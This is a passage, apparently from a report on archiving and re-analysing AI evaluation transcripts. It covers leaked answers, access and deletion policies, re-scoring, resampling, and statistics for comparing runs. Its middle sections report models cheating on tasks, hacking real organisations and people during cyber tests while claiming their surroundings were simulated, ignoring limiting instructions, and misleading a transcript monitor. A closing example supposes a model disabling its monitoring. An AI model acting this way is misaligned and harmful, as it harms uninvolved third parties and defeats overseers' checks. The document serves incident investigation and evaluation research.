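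Leaked answers are a greater danger with transcripts than with bare test tasks, because transcripts often contain the successful steps and sometimes the expected answer. Let p be the share of tasks that a model would pass without help, m the share it passes after seeing the answers, and c the share of tasks that leaked. Its score will be

(1 − c) × p + c × m

If p is 50%, m is 95% and a fifth of the tasks leaked, the score is 59%. The extra nine points look like an improvement in ability.

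Evaluators often add a *canary*, a unique random string that marks a file for exclusion from training data. It works only if developers search for it, and it is lost when someone copies a part of the transcript that doesn't contain it. Evaluators should therefore put it in every transcript, and preferably in every long section.

A better safeguard is to publish the transcripts for a randomly chosen half of the tasks and keep the other half closed. If a later model passes 80% of 100 published tasks but only 55% of 100 unpublished ones, it was probably exposed to the published ones. Small leaks are harder to detect because, with 100 tasks in each half and pass rates near 50%, chance alone will often produce a difference of seven points. Only a gap of about 14 points or more is clear evidence.

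### Open, encrypted, on-site and sealed access

*Open release* gives outsiders the best chance of finding errors. Ballı put the stored calls and five analysis scripts into OSF, a public research repository, so that anyone can recompute the results without new model calls. The raw text matters because scores alone can hide a fault. In Ballı's study, the five-token limit cut off one model's answers and not the other's. With the limit in place, one judge chose the correct answer in about 64% of Turkish items, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when Ballı raised the number of items from 50 to 500. An experiment that exchanged the models that wrote the answers seemed to confirm a real effect, because the gap depended on which model had written them. The gap disappeared when Ballı corrected the limit. Statistical checks had not revealed the fault, and Ballı found it only by reading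 the truncated answers, which someone with only a table of scores could not have done.

*Encrypted release* keeps files away from programs that collect text for training. GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions published in 2023, was released in a password-protected archive with the password on the same page. This stops simple crawlers, but any interested person can still open the archive, as can a developer who wants the questions or an AI agent with a browser. For hazardous material, the evaluator would have to give the key only to approved readers and could not take it back if one of them passed it on.

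*On-site reading* lets outsiders see material that never leaves the building. Researchers from METR and Redwood examined the records of the Hugging Face attack this way at OpenAI's offices. National statistics offices have long used a similar method, in which researchers analyse confidential data in a secure room and staff check the results before anyone takes them out. On-site reading suits long transcripts with secrets scattered through them, because nobody has to redact every secret beforehand. But it is slow, and Tonkin and Tourte note that secure platforms for sensitive data tend to be difficult and expensive to provide. The person who checks the results should work for neither the developer nor the evaluator, since either may want to suppress an unwelcome finding.

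A *sealed deposit* is a record that an independent custodian keeps and nobody may read until an agreed date or event. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes for centuries, mainly so that authors can later prove what they knew and when. In February 1940, the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier, sent the Academy a manuscript on random processes. He died that June. The Academy opened the envelope in 2000, and mathematicians found that he had anticipated important results that others published later. The deposit preserved the evidence, but nobody could use or correct his work for sixty years.

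An AI developer could deposit transcripts, or even encrypted weights, on the condition that an investigator may open them after a serious accident. The custodian would then be a target for thieves, and each extra copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from. The developer can reduce this risk by splitting the decryption key with a method called *secret sharing*. For example, it can divide the key among five organisations so that any three can reconstruct it but two learn nothing about it. If each has a 10% chance of losing its part over twenty years, independently of the others, the chance of losing the key is under 1%. The developer can then spread copies of the encrypted file widely, because a copy is useless without three parts of the key.

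The four kinds of access protect against different risks:

| Access | Hazardous content | Trade secrets | Personal data | Leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | No protection | No protection | Only what redaction achieves | A canary, if developers respect it |
| Encrypted, with a public password | No protection | No protection | Hardly any | Keeps out simple crawlers |
| On-site reading | Good, if someone checks what readers take out | Good, but the owner may also control the findings | Good | Good |
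| Sealed deposit | Good until someone opens it | Good until someone opens it | Good, but people may be unable to see or correct their data | Good, if the test is out of use by then |

One run can use several of these access categories. The K-4 laboratory might publish all scores and half the transcripts, put the 14 most dangerous under seal, and let approved researchers read the rest on site. It should also publish a list of every transcript with its hash and access category, so that readers know how much they cannot see.

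### Deleting records

Some material should be deleted. A live password has no value to future researchers, and participants may withdraw consent for their data to be kept. A detailed weapon design may be so dangerous that even a small chance of theft outweighs its value as evidence. Keeping everything also makes any single leak worse. But a developer could use any of these reasons as a pretext for hiding something, so someone other than the person requesting a deletion should approve it.

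Archivists should mark each deletion, for example by keeping the file's hash and adding a PREMIS deletion event with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Readers can then still use the hash to verify the rest of a Merkle tree. Someone might guess short personal data from its hash, so the archivist should also delete the random value that the evaluator added before hashing, or the hash itself if there was none.

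Removing every copy of a participant's data is difficult when backups are on tape or held by other organisations. An evaluator can prepare by encrypting each participant's data with a separate key. Destroying the key makes all encrypted copies unreadable, provided nobody kept the key or a decrypted version.

Deletions can also make copies of a dataset diverge. Tonkin and Tourte describe how researchers share collections of social media posts as lists of message IDs, because the platforms' terms forbid sharing the posts themselves. Each user then downloads whatever still exists, so every copy is slightly different. An evaluation archive can avoid this by issuing a numbered version after each deletion and recomputing the affected scores before the data disappear. If one of 200 participants withdraws, the archivist can publish the average for the remaining 199 and state that the earlier figure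 included one more person. However, anyone who has both averages can calculate the missing person's score:

x = 200 × (old average) − 199 × (new average)

Rounding the averages limits how precisely anyone can work out a person's score by comparing the averages before and after they withdraw. If the score itself is sensitive, the archivist should wait until several people have withdrawn and then publish one new average that reflects all the withdrawals.

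## Re-scoring, searching and resuming archived runs

An evaluator who has kept the transcripts can re-score them under a different rule or search them for behaviour nobody was looking for at the time. If the model still exists, the evaluator can also restart it from the middle of a transcript to see what else it might have done. Investigators did all of this in 2026, and some had to revise their first conclusions.

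### Scoring old runs under a new rule

To re-score an evaluation, the evaluator writes down the new scoring rule, tests it on a few dozen hand-scored transcripts, and then applies it to every transcript. Correcting only the disputed scores would bias the result, because developers are more likely to dispute a right answer marked wrong than a wrong answer marked right.

The choice of scoring rule can change a result by a factor of more than 20. In June 2026, METR estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.

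A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Estimates of this kind fit an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the chance of success p falls as the task gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 8 and cheats on the other 6. Solving the formula for h gives:

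| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Leave them out | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| Count them as successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 hours | 36 hours |

The same thing happens in a real estimate, which uses tasks of many lengths. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the pass rate moves the horizon a long way. A very long horizon, such as 270 hours (almost seven working weeks), is also less reliable if the test has few tasks of that length, because the figure then comes from extending the curve beyond its data.

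How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often the model does the work as asked should count cheating as failure, although this will underrate a model that could have done the work honestly. Counting it as success overrates a model whose trick worked only because the test was poorly protected. Leaving the runs out inflates the model's score if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, because this removes its hardest tasks. A reader who has the transcripts can apply any of these rules, or a different definition of cheating.

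Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in their ICML paper *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that scores alone are not credible evidence about agents. Shortcuts and faults in the test can raise or lower a score. Limits of the harness can make the score a poor guide to the agent's usefulness in practice. A good score can also hide dangerous actions the agent took on the way to the right answer.

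Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The usual measure of reliability is pass^5, the chance that the agent succeeds at the same task in all five attempts. They found that pass^5 was "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the original set-up did not bring out much of what the agent could do.

Pass^5 is very sensitive to small obstacles. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

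pass^5 = p⁵

An agent that succeeds on 87% of single attempts has a pass^5 of 50%. If a fault in the test lowered that success rate to 80%, pass^5 would drop to 33%, and the agent would look much less dependable than it is.

Re-scoring can correct only some of these faults. If the scorer rejected a right answer, the transcript contains the answer, so the evaluator can change the mark. If a tool description misled the agent, the transcript shows where the agent went wrong, but the evaluator needs a new run to find out whether it would have succeeded with a better description.

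An evaluator who already knows the results can also abuse re-scoring by choosing the rule that gives the most convenient score. Masters and colleagues found that different rules could move scores by more than 20 points. Publishing the result under each defensible rule, as METR did, removes most of the temptation.

### Anthropic's search of its archive

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

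The models had been working on exercises from an outside company, Irregular. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. The earliest incident was in April, so its evidence had been in the archive unread for about three months.

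The review missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this happened because Anthropic had relied on an *agentic search* to get through the volume quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent decides where to look, whereas a conventional program works through a fixed list. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic does not explain why. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident when it scanned the missed transcripts.

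The first search therefore failed because it did not cover that run, before anyone had to judge whether the run's behaviour was acceptable. Assembling a complete set for an outsider requires finding every run that exists, not only those that look suspicious. It would have been better to start with an inventory from the harness's own list of runs, then check off each transcript as the search covered it.

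About seven months passed between the January run and its discovery, so a laboratory that deleted its transcripts after six months would never have found it.

### What a two-stage search can miss

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and training logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) comments that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

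Splitting the search this way saves a great deal of money, because only a cheap program has to look at everything. But an incident has to pass both stages, so the share that the search finds is

share found = s₁ × s₂

where s₁ is the share of incidents that the first stage flags, and s₂ is the share of those that the second stage recognises. If these are 95% and 90%, the search finds 85.5%. Making the reviewer more careful cannot bring back anything among the 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded.

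A filter for internet addresses will miss an incident if the harness cut the address out of a long tool result, or if the agent reached the internet through a machine with a harmless-looking name. It will also miss harm that doesn't involve the internet, such as an agent destroying a colleague's files on an internal server. Anthropic was not looking for that kind of harm, so its result is not evidence that none occurred.

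The second stage has a different weakness, because the transcript can mislead the model that reads it. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on the open internet while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this claim and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

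It would be wrong to conclude that reviewers should always leave out the reasoning. In another of the incidents, involving an unreleased research model, the same monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A careful search would read each flagged transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without. (The monitor was not the reader that Anthropic used in its large search, which did find the Mythos 5 run again.)

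Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much either. If reviewers read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 transcripts contained one, which could still mean up to about 472,000 of the 472 million transcripts.

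Planting test cases works better. The evaluator can take known incidents, change the names, addresses and wording, mix them into the archive and count how many the search finds. This measures only how well the search finds incidents like the planted ones, so the planted incidents should vary as much as possible.

Another safeguard is to search records that the agent did not write, such as network logs, which record data transfers regardless of what the agent wrote about them. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking ability. The team traced them to agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that UK AISI then searched its older transcripts, which contained close to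 four million messages, for similar cases.

### From finding a transcript to explaining it

Anthropic revised its first explanation of its incidents after studying the same transcripts further. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and their reasoning described the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now thinks that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

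In one of the tests behind this change, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the situation in the run kept it from doing so.

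The test does not show what made the difference. Unlike the original model, the fresh copies were also asked a question directly. To find the cause, researchers had to return to the original run and change parts of it.

### Restarting a model with altered evidence

In *resampling*, researchers treat a stored transcript as a starting position. Anthropic's procedure had four steps:

1. Cut the transcript just before a decision of interest.
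2. Leave it as it is, or change one thing in it, such as a tool result, a message from the user or the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning.
3. Let the model continue from there, many times over, for one step or several.
4. Have another model judge each continuation, and compare how often the action occurs with and without the change.

The unreleased research model is a good example of what this can add. It had attacked the systems of an unrelated organisation, but eventually recognised a real company's name, declared it out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a hint that newer models behave better in such situations. It later restarted the model from the same point, for up to ten more actions each time:

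| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details altered to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral phrase | 14% |
| Reasoning opens with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

So the model's good behaviour in the original run was probably lucky. It also depended on evidence that the company was real, because it disappeared without that evidence. Starting the model's reasoning with even the neutral phrase raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the better baseline for measuring the effect of stating that the situation is real.

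The 5.5% is the chance that the model stops within ten actions. The chance that it would ever have stopped depends, as Anthropic points out, on whether its successive decisions are independent. If it has a fresh 5.5% chance in every ten actions, it will stop within 100 actions in 43% of cases (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 300 in 82%. If it tends to stick to a decision to continue, it might never stop. Replays of ten actions can't show which of these is true. The researchers also chose this point because the model had stopped there, and replays from an unusually fortunate moment will nearly always look worse than the original.

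The second experiment used Mythos 5. At points close to the model's harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message limiting it to the systems named in its task, a limit the original instructions had not set. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, in 55% when one of its own turns came between the message and the decision, and in 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

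The experiment shows that a model's own recent actions can outweigh a clear instruction, but not quite that the model forgets instructions within a few turns. When a message is placed three turns back, it comes before actions that the model took without having seen it. The model then reads a history in which it has apparently ignored the message three times, and it may be continuing that pattern. In a live run, most copies would have stopped when the message arrived.

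Researchers can also insert a question at the cut, as if someone had interrupted the run to ask what the model thinks it is doing. The answers depend on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Asking only one version of the question would have given a misleading figure.

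### The same method in a second incident

UK AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of one test. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from one point in that transcript, it began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays. These results suggest that the recorded behaviour was typical of Mythos 5 at that point, whereas the research model's decision to stop was not typical.

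Telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real had different effects in the two investigations. In Anthropic's September experiments, a single line in a tool result stating unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet stopped every attempt by the original route, although in 22% of the replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Vaguer hints made the model more likely to write that the internet might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. UK AISI repeatedly edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

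The incidents differ, and the researchers put the evidence in different places. Either difference could explain the discrepancy, so researchers should not generalise from a single edit. They should try several wordings and positions before claiming that a model does or doesn't respond to a certain kind of evidence.

### Why resampling needs the transcript and the weights

To resume a run, the transcript has to contain exactly what the model had in its context. In long runs this differs from the full history, because the harness periodically replaces older material with a summary (*compaction*). The Mythos 5 run was compacted twice. After the second compaction, the share of inserted questions to which the model answered that its actions might affect real systems jumped from almost zero to about 40%. Someone who restarted the model from the full history instead of the summary might therefore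 see quite different behaviour. The archive has to keep each summary and record when it took effect. A provider's shortened version of the model's reasoning can't replace the original, because the model did not act on the shortened text.

UK AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a standard summary of its earlier actions instead of the full transcript. A summary makes it easier to change one fact while keeping everything else the same, but it represents the original run less faithfully.

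How a resumed run continues depends on the model's weights. Anthropic also gave the stored transcripts to other models, and the results varied widely. In replays from the point where Claude Opus 4.7 had first come across a real company, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Replays with other models are useful for comparing models, but they cannot explain why Opus 4.7 acted as it did. A model may also act differently when it continues a history that another model wrote.

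For this reason, METR wants outside investigators to be able to read complete transcripts and run every model involved in an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had transcripts but could not run the main model. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can re-analyse it. But Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, so most readers cannot repeat the replays.

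### What simulated tool results do to the conclusion

Replaying a single step doesn't require the environment, but it shows only what the model would try next. Longer replays soon require tool results that weren't recorded, so Anthropic had a Claude model make them up.

Invented replies would be a tolerable approximation in most experiments, but here they interfere with what the researchers are studying, which is how a model behaves on the real internet. If a reply contains something implausible, the model may correctly conclude that its surroundings are simulated. If it then takes a harmful action, that action is less alarming than the same action in the original run.

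Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because the same simulator and judging model affect both conditions. This is reasonable as long as the simulator works equally well in both. If the researchers add a statement to a transcript that a machine is real, and the simulator then answers like a toy, only the edited version contains the contradiction, and the comparison is no longer fair.

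Every replay also starts with the earlier part of the transcript, including any misconduct in it. To avoid this, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which models started from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary tests. In all the runs with severe harm, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

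Opinions differ on how much this last point excuses. Anthropic is wary of extending the results to the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports UK AISI's own simulated experiments and recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. In those experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

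UK AISI has the better argument on whether the fault exists, because a model that convinces itself on poor grounds that it is in a simulation can do the same on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's caution is more appropriate for the percentages, because a rate of 82% in an invented exercise is weak evidence of how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use.

### METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents

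METR does not appear to have published its investigation of the four Anthropic incidents by early December 2026, so its assessment of the records is unknown. Two other METR publications on Anthropic are easy to mistake for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an internal company report from August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that it is separate from the work on the incidents.

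The broad terms of the incident investigation are public. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period, and that employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR run the models involved, which would allow METR to repeat the replays independently.

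It is less certain how much of the evidence METR will be able to publish. For its assessment of research speed, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. If it does the same for the incidents, readers will at least know which of its conclusions rest on transcripts they cannot see.

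## Testing whether a new run agrees with an archived one

A re-run will almost certainly produce different outputs from the archived run, so the two can agree only in a looser sense. Their scores may differ by no more than chance would explain, the model may pass the same tasks in both runs, or both runs may support the same conclusion.

Two runs can have similar overall scores but disagree on individual prompts and rankings. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts three times on one day, without changing anything. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, yet between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss. Most of the switches cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The tested model's rank was less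 stable than its score, at 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three runs.

Rankings are more stable when models' scores are further apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents optimise programs, the first, second and last of eight agents kept their ranks in all three rounds, and only agents with similar scores swapped.

### Comparing totals and comparing tasks

Suppose an archived run passed 124 of 200 tasks (62%) and a new run passed 110 (55%). Much current practice for comparing such scores goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who applied standard methods from other experimental sciences to language models. If only the totals survive, the standard error of the difference is

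SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and n is the number of tasks. This gives 4.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 7-point drop, from −2.6 to 16.6. It includes zero, so the totals do not show that anything changed.

Now suppose that both runs have item records. They show that the new run failed 30 tasks that the archived run had passed, and passed 16 that it had failed. With b tasks lost and c gained, the *paired* formula is

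SE = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n]

The standard error falls to 3.4 points and the interval narrows to 0.4–13.6, which excludes zero. The scores are the same as before, but someone with the item records can detect a change that can't be detected from the totals alone.

Pairing helps because some tasks are easier for the model in both runs. If the two runs' results had been unrelated, the new run would have lost about 56 tasks and gained 42. The unpaired formula allows for that much disagreement, while the paired formula uses the actual disagreement. With the same totals but only 16 losses and 2 gains, the paired interval would have been 3 to 11 percentage points.

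The evidence in the main example is still weak, which is a reason for an investigator to do more runs. An exact McNemar's test gives p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the probability that 46 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 16.

A paired comparison also requires matching each old result to the corresponding new one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes of 5,000 items under each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not use McNemar's test and had to compare the averages of three runs instead. Stable task identifiers would have avoided this with almost no extra work. Once the results are matched, software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculations from item-level results.

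Whether the new score changes the conclusion depends on what the score is used to decide. If a developer restricts any model that passes at least 60% of these tasks, the archived score triggers the restriction and the new one does not. But the archived score had a 95% interval from about 55% to 69%, so it did not establish whether the model's true pass rate was above or below 60%.

### Related tasks

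Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Many tests contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one text or several faults in one program, and a model that misunderstands the text may fail the whole group. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group are correlated. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, but on another reading test it was only 10% larger.

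For groups of equal size m, a common approximation multiplies the standard error by

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the changes within a group. If the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five and ρ is 0.3, the paired standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.0 points. The interval becomes −2.8 to 16.8, and the advantage of having item records has gone. Even a correlation of 0.04 is enough to bring zero back into the interval. The archive should therefore record which tasks share a source.

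Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated, so ten attempts at each of 200 tasks do not amount to 2,000 independent tasks. The evaluator should average the attempts at each task before calculating the standard error.

### When the test finds no difference

An interval that includes zero does not show that two runs agree. In the totals-only comparison, the data were compatible with both no change and a drop of 16 points. If the test is small enough, the interval will be so wide that it includes zero for almost any archived result.

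To show that two runs agree, an investigator has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then rule out anything larger. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*. With a margin of 5 points, one test tries to rule out a drop of 5 points or more, and the other a rise of 5 points or more. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this method shifts the burden of proof, because the data have to demonstrate equivalence.

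In the main example, the paired 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 12.5. The data rule out a rise of 5 points (p = 0.0002) but not a drop of 5 points (p = 0.72), so the runs fail the equivalence test. The table adds three other possible results with the same rate of disagreement, 23% of tasks:

| Data | Drop in score | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Agreement within 5 points shown? |
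|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, totals only | 7 | −2.6 to 16.6 | −1.1 to 15.1 | No | No |
| 200 tasks, 30 lost and 16 gained | 7 | 0.4 to 13.6 | 1.5 to 12.5 | Yes | No |
| 200 tasks, 23 lost and 23 gained | 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 | −5.6 to 5.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 tasks, 115 lost and 115 gained | 0 | −3.0 to 3.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 tasks, 260 lost and 200 gained | 3 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

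The two scores in the third row are identical, but the test still cannot show agreement within 5 points. At this rate of disagreement, an evaluator would need about 790 tasks for an 80% chance of showing such agreement, even if nothing had changed.

The findings in the last row are compatible because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, for example, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10.

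The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it aimed to distinguish differed by 30 to 48 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* also used 5 points, but the effect under study was itself that size, so a successful test was still compatible with an effect that large. Investigators should fix the margin before the new run, because anyone who has already seen the data can choose a margin that the result will pass.

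Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the main example, that margin is 12.5 points with item records and 15.1 without them. Readers can then decide whether agreement that loose is useful to them.

Close agreement between two runs applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning on, the two models behaved almost identically on questions about self-interest. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice chose the aligned answer 30 points less often. A re-run using only the default setting, which has reasoning on, would not have shown this change.

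### How much the original varied

An investigator who finds that the results of 46 of 200 tasks differ between the new run and the archived one needs to know how many would differ between two runs of the original. The investigator can learn this only from repeated runs of the original.

Consider a task that the model passes with probability p. Two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the difference between them. So if nothing has changed, and chance acts separately on each task, the standard error of the difference in score is

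SE = √(D/n)

where D is the share of tasks on which two unchanged runs disagree. Suppose the archive holds a second original run that disagreed with the first on 44 of the 200 tasks. D is then 0.22 and the standard error is 3.3 points. The 46 changes in the new run are about what one would expect, and only their uneven direction hints at a real decline. If the two original runs had disagreed on only 10 tasks, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and a 7-point drop would be very strong evidence of change.

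This calculation treats the 200 tasks as fixed, which suits a check on an archived score. A claim that the model has become worse at this kind of work in general must also allow for the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the fixed set of tasks *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on tasks of that kind in general *generalized accuracy*. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication.

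The baseline has to come from the same model and settings, because noise varies widely. In *Accelerate Bench*, the standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 points for one agent and 3.9 for another. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be only noise.

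Item records also make the baseline more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated a model answering 100 questions five times each by pure chance. Estimates of the noise based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual answers. But the item-level method assumes that chance acts on each task separately, so it misses anything that affects a whole session. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's readings differed by up to about 3 points between servers. It is therefore sensible to spread the original runs over several days and, where possible, several machines, although Zhu and Zhang found that an extra day made no measurable difference.

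Repeated runs also show which changes deserve attention. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 varied. Someone should read the transcripts if a new run fails several of the 15 that always passed, but a failure on one of the 16 that varied means little.

To decide whether the pattern of passes has changed as a whole, Yorke subtracts the ordinary disagreement:

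excess = d(old, new) − [d(old, old) + d(new, new)] / 2

Two runs can be compared by the share of items on which they differ. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of the outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. Repeat runs with the same instructions differed on 21.2% of outcomes under the old instructions and 19.3% under the new ones. Subtracting the average of those two rates from 26.9% leaves an excess of 6.7 points, although the overall score moved by only half a point. The calculation needs at least two runs under each condition, so it can't be done if the archive holds only one original run.

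Collecting more answers in a new run cannot fully make up for having too few in the archive. In an example by Miller with 198 questions and one answer per question from each model, a difference between two models must be about 13 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. With ten answers per question from each model, about 7.5 points is enough. Under the same assumptions, one archived answer and ten new ones per question would lower the detectable difference only to 10.8 points, and no number of new answers would bring it below 10.5. Once the provider has retired the original model, nobody can collect more answers from it to lower that limit.

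If the scorer is a language model, its variation adds to the noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of prompts made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. The best precaution is to have the same scorer mark the archived and new transcripts together, so that its biases largely cancel if they affect both sets equally.

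### Behaviour that appeared once

Comparing averages is little help when the archived finding is a single event. Suppose a model tried to disable its monitoring in one of 1,000 archived runs, and a developer then reports 1,000 new runs without a case. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing nothing is

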